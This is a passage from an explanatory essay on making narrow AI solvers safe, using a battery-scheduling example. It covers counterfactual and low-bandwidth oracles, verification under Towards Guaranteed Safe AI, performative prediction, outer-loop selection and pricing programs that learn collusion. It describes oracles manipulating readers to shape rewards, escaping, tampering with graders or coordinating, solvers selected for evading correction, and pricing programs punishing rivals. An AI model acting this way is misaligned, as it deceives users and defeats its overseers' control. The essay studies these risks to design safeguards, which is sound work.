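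The conclusion about "most oracles" follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it is not a finding about real systems. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst because they did not know how capable future systems would be or how easy people are to manipulate. They reasoned that a design safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would also be safe against a weaker one.

The important assumption for a narrow solver is that the reward depends on what happens after people read the answer, which isn't true of the battery solver's score. The paper's two remedies are for systems that have to predict events in the world, whose scores are harder to keep separate from users' reactions.

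### The counterfactual oracle

The first remedy is the counterfactual oracle described earlier, which earns a reward only when chance determines that nobody will read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o)

The symbols mean:

- E is an *erasure*, the event that the answer stays hidden from people;
- I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if people read the answer;
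- F is the quantity the question asks about, such as a company's profit;
- o is the oracle's answer;
- S is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score for stating the true average of F. One example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

The oracle can earn a reward only if its answer stays hidden, so its best answer is the average value of F in that case.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction, but 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction if people did see one. A published prediction of 6 would then lead to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would lead to a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

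The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, which is correct if the prediction stays hidden but 1.8 too low once people have read it. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. Users therefore get less accurate predictions on the questions where a prediction influences the result.

The design also requires that the automatic grader have the right answer even when the oracle's answer stays hidden, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody still has to test the treatment. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the grader. In the discussion thread *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant objects that this only moves the problem to the grader, which must now withstand a superintelligence, and that designers cannot inspect the hidden answers for signs of tampering.

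The oracle must optimize only for the present question, because otherwise it could use an answer that people read to improve its later rewards. Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that training may not produce such an oracle. He also considers an oracle that expects a hostile group to take control of its reward and so gives answers that benefit that group.

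Finally, people must not get the same information from somewhere else. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who don't get to see an answer will ask again in different words. The oracle's reward would then come from a world in which people had read an answer much like the hidden one.

They also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the same prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer stays hidden while people read the other's. In the fictional company's case, if one oracle predicts b, the other's best answer is 4.2 + 0.6b, and vice versa. Both conditions hold only when each oracle predicts 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction the design was meant to prevent.

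Each erasure also withholds an answer from the people who need it. With one question a day and a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle would have an answer graded only three or four times a year. A higher chance would give it more feedback but withhold more answers.

Holtman proposes a version that never withholds a real answer. The erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle then has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, since that would have told them as little as a blank screen.

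### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other remedy limits what the oracle can say. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For a longer list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Designers who are unsure of that length may have to use a much smaller list than they would like.

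People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. For example, the oracle might name the company whose shares will do best over the coming week. It gets a reward of 1 if that company comes top, 0 if it comes last, and something in between for other places. The answer can therefore still affect the reward by influencing its readers. An oracle that would benefit from escaping still has an incentive to escape, but none of its available answers would let it do so. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, can give answers of any length, and its design protects against escape by removing the incentive.

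A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose company A's shares would rise by 3% and company B's by 2%, and a recommendation from the oracle adds 5% to either. Whichever company the oracle names will then rise the most (A by 8% or B by 7%). Either answer earns the full reward, so the oracle is choosing the winner rather than predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise asking only questions whose best answer doesn't depend on which answer the oracle gives.

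The design also assumes that the oracle is rewarded for one answer at a time and cannot cooperate with other oracles. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, and the designers believe that messages of up to five bits are safe. They could ask two oracles for five bits of the answer each. Each oracle can send 32 different five-bit messages, but together they can produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody has established that all of those are safe. The arrangement is sound if the designers can grade the first half before asking for the second. In a later post, *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong accepts that oracles able to coordinate could defeat both of his designs, but says they would not necessarily try.

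### How much can a battery schedule convey?

The battery solver also chooses from a fixed list of outputs, which limits how much information each one can carry. One bit can distinguish two options, so a choice among 3²⁴ (about 282 billion) schedules carries at most log₂(3²⁴) = 24 × 1.585 ≈ 38 bits. That is enough to spell any sequence of eight letters, but not every sequence of nine. Counting only the 2²⁴ feasible schedules lowers the maximum to 24 bits, or five letters. Fixed rules for choosing between equally good schedules would lower it further.

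A single schedule is therefore too small to contain a working program or a persuasive argument, however capable the solver is. The figure covers only the contents of the schedule. Someone who can see how long the solver took might learn a little more, and a series of schedules can carry more information than a single schedule.

Limiting the information in a plan does not limit the harm it can cause. Suppose an electrician is working on the battery's cables between 2 and 3 p.m., and nobody has disconnected the automatic controls. If the schedule lists "discharge" for that hour, the electrician could die, even though that entry carries less than two bits. The danger comes from the stored energy and the person beside it, and the schedule only has to trigger the discharge. Similarly, a "yes" from an oracle could release a billion pounds if someone has made the payment depend on the answer.

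A small capacity also doesn't guarantee that the solver will miss a rare and harmful schedule. If one schedule in a billion would cause a particular accident, about 282 of the possible schedules would do so. A schedule chosen at random would almost never be one of them, but if causing the accident raised a schedule's score, the solver would return one every time.

The battery solver's score does not include accidents, but the solver sells when prices are high, and the price may be highest while the electrician is at work.

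## What does checking the plan before use add?

A second program can check each battery schedule and block any that breaks a rule. It examines only the schedule, so it works the same way whether the schedule came from branch and bound, a trader or a neural network. But it enforces only written rules, and many different schedules may pass.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* builds such a check from the three parts mentioned earlier: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

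In slightly simplified notation, π is the system's policy, m is the world model, and ψ(π, m) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the policy meets the specification. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system passes if it falls within a permitted range. For the battery, ψ could be the probability that a schedule keeps the stored energy within its limits, and the firm could require a probability of at least 0.999.

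The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification. Where effects are uncertain, it should cover too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, the paper suggests that the model list the things a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier check the specification against each of them.

The paper also grades each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for people to read, and specifications range from none at all to a complete account of everything people might want. The battery example would rate well on verification because anyone can check the sums. Its specification would rate only near the middle, since it covers a few properties that are easy to write down.

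### Checking a battery schedule

The firm can use the solver's own equation for stored energy as the world model. Suppose its specification has three rules:

| Rule | What the verifier checks | Schedules that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Charge limit: stored energy stays between 0 and 1 MWh | The running total after each hour | 2²⁴ (16.8 million) |
| End-of-day charge: the battery is full at midnight | The final running total | 2²³ (8.4 million) |
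| Power limit: no discharging from noon to 2 p.m., when local solar panels fill the line | The moves for those two hours | 2²² (4.2 million) |

Each schedule that respects the charge limit corresponds to one pattern of full and empty at the end of each hour. The end-of-day rule fixes the last entry in the pattern, which halves the number of schedules. The power limit halves it again, because only four of the eight possible patterns at noon, 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. involve no discharge.

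In the earlier three-hour example, the most profitable plan was to hold, charge, then discharge. That plan fails the end-of-day rule because it leaves the battery empty. The best plan that passes is to hold, charge, then hold, which costs £20 and leaves energy for the next morning. If the engineer adds the rule only to the verifier, the solver will keep proposing the £50 plan and the verifier will keep rejecting it, so both programs need the rule.

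Once the solver has the rules, every plan it returns should satisfy them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes such planners as self-verifying. A separate verifier still protects the firm against bugs in the solver, and it can be a much simpler program. The paper notes that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find.

### What does a certificate prove?

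Ammann describes certificates as the evidence that a system meets its specifications. The schedule and its 24 running totals are enough evidence for the three battery rules, because anyone can redo the sums. This evidence proves that the schedule satisfies the rules *if* the battery starts empty, behaves as the equation predicts and carries out the schedule as written.

The certificate doesn't show that the schedule is safe for the electrician who is working on the cables between 2 and 3 p.m. A schedule that discharges in that hour passes all three rules. The firm could add a rule against discharging while anyone is at the cables, but the verifier would then need an accurate maintenance rota. Ammann accepts that as verification scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit both carefully.

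Small errors in the model also add up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1% per hour, this gives at least 97.6% for a 24-hour schedule but only about 0.02% for a year-long schedule. These are lower bounds, so the longer schedule might do much better, but the certificate would give the firm almost no assurance that it will. The paper suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

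A model can also be too cautious and rule out every plan. Suppose the battery's meter is accurate to within 0.02 MWh. A battery that reads empty might hold 0.02 MWh, so a full charge could take it to 1.02 MWh. A verifier that allows for this would reject every schedule, since the battery has to charge at some point to be full at midnight. The firm would have to buy a better meter, charge the battery less or relax the rule.

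The firm can also keep checking after it approves the plan. If the metered charge differs from the model's prediction, the software can cancel the remaining moves and hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this kind of monitoring, along with a backup controller for systems that cannot safely stop, such as a car in traffic.

None of these checks changes the solver's incentives as long as the verifier's verdict does not affect the score. If the solver calls the verifier during its search and gives rejected schedules a score of zero, a causal path runs from the schedule, through the verdict, to the score. The solver then has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict. This incentive is useful if the verifier works correctly. But if a bug made the verifier skip the charge limit at 6 p.m., when prices peak, the solver could score higher with a schedule that sells energy the battery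 doesn't hold and buys it back an hour later.

### Choosing among plans that pass

Suppose the firm will accept any passing schedule with a forecast profit within £5 of the best, and a quarter of the passing schedules qualify, leaving 2²⁰ schedules (about a million). The choice among them carries log₂(2²⁰) = 20 bits, which we can call the solver's *discretion*. The rules and the profit requirement remove 18 of the 38 bits that the action set allows, but the remaining 20 are still enough to spell any four letters.

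The certificate gives no reason to prefer one of these schedules to another. If half of them discharge while the electrician is at work, the firm has the same evidence for those as for the harmless half. The solver's choice among them matters more when nobody knows how the program makes it, as can happen with a learned component, than when the solver ranks schedules by profit alone.

A tie-breaking rule could remove the solver's discretion. For example, the firm could write each schedule as a string of the letters C, D and H, and require the acceptable schedule that comes first alphabetically. But if the verifier checks only whether the schedule it receives is acceptable, the solver could return any of the million acceptable schedules and still pass. To enforce the rule, the verifier has to establish that every alphabetically earlier schedule is unacceptable.

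Drawing a schedule at random from a list the solver supplies has the same weakness. The solver could submit a list with only one schedule, so the verifier would have to confirm that the list was complete.

For a single battery, the verifier could do all this itself. With only two charge levels and 24 hours, it could find the best schedule by working backwards from midnight with fewer than 100 sums, and the firm wouldn't need the solver. With 300 batteries sharing a power line, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of charge levels, so the verifier would need the solver to supply a proof, such as the ceilings from branch and bound.

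One critic of guaranteed safe AI raises a similar point in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The critic asks what share of economically valuable work would be covered if developers plan to use powerful systems only where they can verify both "soundness and uniqueness". Soundness here means that the answer is correct, and uniqueness means that no other answer would do. The battery can meet both conditions, but most requests for advice, designs or software have many acceptable answers.

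### Exact search and good-enough search

A proof that one schedule scores higher than every other leaves the solver no discretion, because only one output can pass. A proof that no schedule scores higher is weaker, because it allows ties. If the price is the same in every hour, each of the 2²² schedules that follow the three rules costs the price of one MWh, since each starts with an empty battery and ends with a full one. All of them are optimal, so the solver still has 22 bits of discretion.

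The disadvantage of exact search is that it finds every error in the model that raises a score. Suppose a firm has 1,000 possible schedules. The model is right about 999 of them, the best of which would earn £100. It forecasts £110 for the remaining schedule, which would really earn £60. Different ways of searching give different results:

- An exact solver always returns the faulty schedule, so the firm earns £60.
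- A search that scores 100 schedules at random and returns the best has a 10% chance of including the faulty one. If it does, it returns it.
- A random draw from the 20 schedules with forecasts of at least £95 picks the faulty one 5% of the time. If the other 19 would earn £97 on average, the firm earns about £95.

Weaker search therefore exploits fewer errors, but it leaves more than one acceptable output. The random draw works well because the solver doesn't control which schedule is picked. If it could choose among the 20 schedules itself, it could return the faulty one every day and the forecast would still meet the £95 requirement. A firm that gives up exact search to protect itself from model errors therefore also needs to control how the solver chooses among acceptable schedules.

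*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* favours specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because once they are satisfied there is no pressure to optimize further. A solver required to earn at least £95 can stop when it finds a plan that does so, whereas one told to earn as much as possible must keep searching until no plan scores higher. The paper also warns that a rule that works well in normal use may fail when a strong optimizer treats it as a target, so a verifier needs a more accurate specification when the solver is stronger.

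### Reporting only whether a proof exists

People have to trust a system less when it has fewer acceptable outputs. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this to its limit in a dialogue where Alice proposes safer and safer versions of a question-answering system and Bob finds a problem with each. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, and he points out that its circuits give off radio waves. She limits each answer to a few bits, and he worries that the answer's timing could carry information.

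Alice's final design works on theorems people have chosen in advance. The system looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and passes it to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work.

A theorem usually has many proofs, and a system could send people a message through its choice of proof. With a verifier, people see only a 1 if the proof is valid or a 0 if it isn't. If the verifier is correct, the system can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, whatever its goals. It could still withhold a proof it had found, so a 0 doesn't show that no proof exists. The system therefore controls at most one bit of what people see, and only for theorems it can prove.

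Bob still objects that the design is useless for protecting the world from dangerous AI. He thinks researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need without also knowing whether it is true, because most of their work is finding the right theorem to state. Alice suggests letting the system propose theorems, but Bob replies that this would again give it many ways to influence people.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an intermediate design, an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and builds a library of formal facts. The agent would learn mathematics and computer science but little about the outside world. According to the paper, this should restrict its potential for power-seeking. Unlike Alice's system, it would have some choice over which facts to add.

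The battery firm is in a better position than Bob's researchers because it knows exactly what question to ask. But it needs a schedule, not just a verdict of 1 or 0, so it must either allow the solver some discretion or obtain a proof that leaves the solver none.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The tool did not cover the landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only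 from about 50% to 40%.

He thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would need detailed data about a human body's initial state and would have to simulate years of the virus's effects on it. One of the most advanced simulations by 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

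One reader of Dickson's post objects that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes much narrower proposals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That proof wouldn't require simulating a body, but the machine would give no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that the approach requires only a quantifiable bound on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. This answers the criticism that its supporters promise certainty, but a bound on real-world failures still depends on the model.

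*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. A model can include its own uncertainty, though this weakens the guarantee. Any other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. And if an AI system could carry out a complicated plan to take control, the world must be predictable enough for someone to build an accurate model. This last answer applies to deliberate plans but not to accidents. The battery solver could electrocute someone without any model of people, so its ability to do harm is not evidence that anyone could predict the harm.

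The critics also doubt that cautious models will be precise enough to prove anything useful. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope that they will be "risible" and adds that monitoring a system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The commenter is wrong about monitoring, because a proof assumes that the model is right, and monitoring tests that assumption. The doubt about precision is harder to answer without working examples. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but says that suitable world models are still hard to build.

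How much assurance a proof can give the firm about its battery schedule depends on the claim being proved. A proof can settle completely whether the schedule contains 24 permitted moves, because that is a question about symbols. It can give useful but conditional assurance that the schedule will keep the real battery within its limits, because the battery is a well-understood machine and the schedule covers one day. Whether the schedule will hurt anyone depends on facts that the model leaves out.

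### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to test this approach in industry. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of work on applications and planned £8.4 million for a second. Nine research teams took part in the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

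The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project is the closest to the battery example. It aims to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and small batteries that are too numerous for one central program to schedule. Researchers have tried learned controllers instead, but grid operators haven't adopted them because the controllers lack safety guarantees, which SAGEflex aims to provide. Another team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with industrial partners on tools.

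ARIA has since cancelled the second phase for physical applications, though existing projects will be completed and a few may receive extensions. It had hoped to show that a restricted system could be a safer alternative to open access to powerful general-purpose models, but developers released such models sooner than it expected. ARIA (2025) said it dropped the model-training work because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help.

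The programme now focuses on cybersecurity under Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director. It has committed £22 million to eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann also leads a separate call, opened in September 2026, for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A specialist partner will then try to break the software.

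Verification has a stronger practical record in cybersecurity. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This fits Dickson's argument, because a proof can cover software, which is a system of symbols, more fully than it can cover a power grid.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its published accounts describe plans, models and partnerships in energy and supply chains, but no certified schedule in routine use on a grid.

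## What changes when the solver is run again and again?

The firm runs the solver every day to get a battery schedule. Each run's score counts only what happens before midnight, but the effects of a schedule can last longer. Yesterday's sales may have changed today's prices, engineers may have refitted the price forecast to last month's data, and the firm may have switched to a version of the solver that made more money.

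| Case | What one run passes on | Battery example | Can it favour schedules that influence later runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | Nothing | Each forecast depends only on the weather | No |
| Changed inputs | A changed world | Yesterday's sales lower the prices in today's forecast | No |
| Retraining | New data | Engineers refit the forecast every month | Not deliberately, but a faulty model can have a similar result |
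| Selection | The solver itself | The firm keeps the version with the highest profits | Yes, if the profits include the effects of earlier schedules |

An *outer loop* is a process that retrains, selects or adjusts solvers based on how earlier runs turned out.

If the runs are independent, repeating them for a year creates no new incentive. A worse schedule today can't raise tomorrow's score, and even if it could, today's score wouldn't include the benefit. The small risk of an accident in each run still adds up over the year.

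### When yesterday's schedule changes today's forecast

A large battery lowers the price when it sells and raises it when it buys. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) includes a simple model of this:

price = price without the battery − α × (energy sold − energy bought)

Here α is the change in price for each MWh. The effect can be noticeable in practice. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) recalculated the results of Australian electricity auctions after changing one battery's bids. The most profitable change moved the regional price by $1.28 per MWh in the median case and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases.

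Suppose α is £5, and that without the battery the price would be £70 at 6 p.m. and £68 at 7 p.m. every day. The firm uses each day's prices as its forecast for the next day.

| Day | Forecast for 6 p.m. | Forecast for 7 p.m. | Solver sells at | Price received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £70 | £68 | 6 p.m. | £65 |
| 2 | £65 | £68 | 7 p.m. | £63 |
| 3 | £70 | £63 | 6 p.m. | £65 |

The solver's earlier sales change its later inputs, which keeps it switching between the two hours. But it has no incentive to influence those inputs. It doesn't sell at 6 p.m. on the first day in order to change the second day's forecast, and the switching costs the firm £2 every other day.

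An engineer could stop the switching by adding α to the domain model. The schedule would then affect the modelled price, which affects the score, so the solver would have an instrumental control incentive on that day's prices, but still no incentive to influence the next day's. For example, a firm with ten such batteries would earn £200 by selling all ten MWh at 6 p.m., when the price would fall to £20, but £440 by selling five in each hour.

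### Performative prediction

Firms often retrain their models when the data changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when the model itself caused the change. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

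Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model's predictions. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one case and ℓ is the error on it. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good model:

- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all.
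- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error on the data that it produced itself, so retraining on those data would not change it.

Their example is a biased coin. Each toss comes with a known feature x, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε is the strength of the prediction's own effect. With squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results for x = 1 are:

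| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once in use | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone used a prediction | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads because this makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The gain from overstating outweighs the error it adds.

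Repeated retraining doesn't produce this model. The first model predicts 70%, engineers observe 74% and refit, then they observe 74.8%, and the predictions settle at 75%. Each round selects the model that best fits the latest data, taking those data as fixed. It never compares the data that different models would produce, so it can't reveal that an overstated prediction would make the coin easier to predict. Feedback alone therefore doesn't amount to pursuing influence.

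Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise, the model may never settle. The battery's forecast doesn't settle because a difference of a few pounds moves the whole sale from one hour to the other.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has influenced its data. The stable model predicts the coin's behavior exactly, even though it has made the coin more lopsided. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning roughly that no practical test could tell the two apart.

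### Retraining can raise prices by mistake

Retraining can also produce results that look like a strategy. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each firm's sales are 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. If each firm knew this formula and responded to the other's price, both would charge £4. A single owner of both firms would charge £6 for each product.

Suppose instead that each firm fits a line to its own past prices and sales and ignores its rival. If the two prices have always risen and fallen together, each firm's sales seem to fall by one unit for every £1 increase, although they would fall by two if it raised its price alone. The fitted line is sales = 12 − price, and the best price on that line is £6. Both firms therefore charge the monopoly price, though neither has tried to cooperate or even modelled the other.

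Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) prove in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this can happen even if the firms start with independent random prices. Once the firms start refitting and optimizing, their prices begin to move together. Final prices are above the competitive level if the firms' average starting prices are fairly similar and either all above or all below that level. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible starting points meet this condition. Simulations based on the rental market around Boston gave similar results.

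The pricing rule in this model is short-sighted and includes no threats or rewards. A battery firm could make a similar mistake if its rivals' batteries usually sell power at the same time as its own. It may attribute the whole fall in price to its own sales and sell too little at the evening peak. Customers would pay more, but the solver would have no incentive to raise prices on later days.

### Selecting the solvers that did best

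If a firm tried many models on the coin and kept the one with the lowest error in use, it would choose the one that predicts 83%, a result that retraining did not produce. Each model's error would depend partly on how the model influences its own data, so the firm would be selecting for influence even though nobody had asked for it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with learning algorithms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. Krueger et al. call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the algorithm would adopt the behaviour with enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the algorithm does adopt it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

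The first test is a prediction task with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best prediction for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and 0 in the other. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the environment moves to the zero-variance state at the next step, where the first number is perfectly predictable.

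With σ² = 1, honest predictions of 0 and 0 have an expected total squared error of 2 at every step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number, but this removes the error on the first number one step later. Its expected total is then about 1.25 per step.

Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions after each step to reduce the error on that step, almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task by the time of the comparison, so the outer loop was likely to copy it. With large populations, the learners often failed the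 test.

### A dilemma against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The same structure could arise with a battery if a rival firm responded to heavy selling at the peak by selling heavily itself the next day. "Defect" would then mean selling everything at the peak, and "cooperate" would mean holding some energy back. The table gives the rewards from the test, with invented battery profits in brackets.

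| | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | ½ (£60) | −½ (£40) |
| Cooperate now | 0 (£50) | −1 (£30) |

Defecting always earns £10 more today than cooperating, so a solver scored only on today's earnings will defect. But a solver that always cooperates earns £50 a day, compared with £40 for one that always defects.

Krueger and colleagues set the learner's discount rate to γ = 0. In the power-seeking theorems, extra options further ahead had no value at this setting. The designers want the learner to consider only the present reward, so it passes the test if it mostly defects. Without an outer loop, learners trained with REINFORCE, a standard method, passed. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate, and they did so more often when the population was larger and the intervals were shorter.

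The outer loop revealed the incentive even when it compared rewards from a single step. Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations and ran a separate experiment on each:

- *A longer view.* An outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps can see the benefit of earlier cooperation. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop, learners cooperated only if it counted more than one step.
- *Correlation.* A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it is probably collecting the benefit. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can make this mistake without any outer loop. With γ = 0, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

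The Q-learning result depended on an artificial start. The learner began with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, in a state where it had just cooperated. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

In the battery example, suppose the firm runs several versions of the solver in different regions, each with a different lowest price it will accept. After a month, the firm copies the version with the highest measured profit to every region. This is the version that holds energy back. Its search still ends at midnight and includes no rival, but the firm has given it a disposition that is profitable over many days.

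The fifth premise of the argument for narrow solvers was that the program contains no other process that selects outputs by a different standard. This can be true of each version of the program even if the firm's outer loop selects outputs by a different standard. A defence of the solver therefore has to cover how the firm chooses it as well as the program itself.

Selection can also favour solvers that avoid correction. In the earlier example with overrides, schedule B earned more than schedule A because the trader overrode B less often. If the firm keeps the version with the higher recorded profits, it may keep one whose faults the trader rarely notices, as long as the damage doesn't appear in the accounts before the firm compares the versions. This can happen even if no version has a model of the trader.

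The closed action set still limits what selection can find. Every version returns a schedule of 24 moves, so the firm can only select for effects that a schedule can have, such as changes in prices, rivals' behaviour or what the trader notices. The firm must also have a version that produces the effect, and a firm comparing three versions is less likely to have one than a training process with 1,000 learners.

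### A recommender that changed its users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click on. That article goes at the top of the page, which makes users of that type more interested in its topic and more likely to return if they already liked it. The network can therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

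Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

These changes also happened without the outer loop, because Krueger and colleagues had built them into the simulation. The evidence for a revealed incentive is that the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, but this happened only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, the outer loop caused less change. The results also required a fairly even mix of users at the start and an audience that changed faster than its interests did. The simulation shows that an outer loop can increase these changes, but its designers call it "an extremely crude representation of reality", so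 the size of the effect is weak evidence about actual news sites.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish

A learning program can also acquire a long-term strategy without an outer loop if it has memory and gives weight to later rewards. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two Q-learning programs that sold competing products in a simulated market. Each program could only choose one of 15 prices. It stored both firms' last prices, which gave 225 possible situations, and kept an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation. It chose at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

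The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means the firms earn as much as a monopoly. With a discount rate of 0.95, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

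To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the price cut unprofitable. So the programs had learned to punish price cuts, rather than simply failing to learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

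The gain depended heavily on how much the programs valued later profits. It fell from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor fell to 0.35, and about 12 of those 16 points could come from the limited choice of prices. The gain rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Programs with no memory also made only small gains. Adding competitors reduced the gain less, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

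The closed action set didn't prevent this. Each program could choose from only fifteen prices, but it could still influence the other's later choices because the other reacted to its prices. This is a modest form of power, confined to the market, but it shows that a program limited to ordinary business decisions can learn to influence others over time. The battery solver, by contrast, has no memory of its rivals and gives no weight to tomorrow's profits.

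### From simulations to real markets

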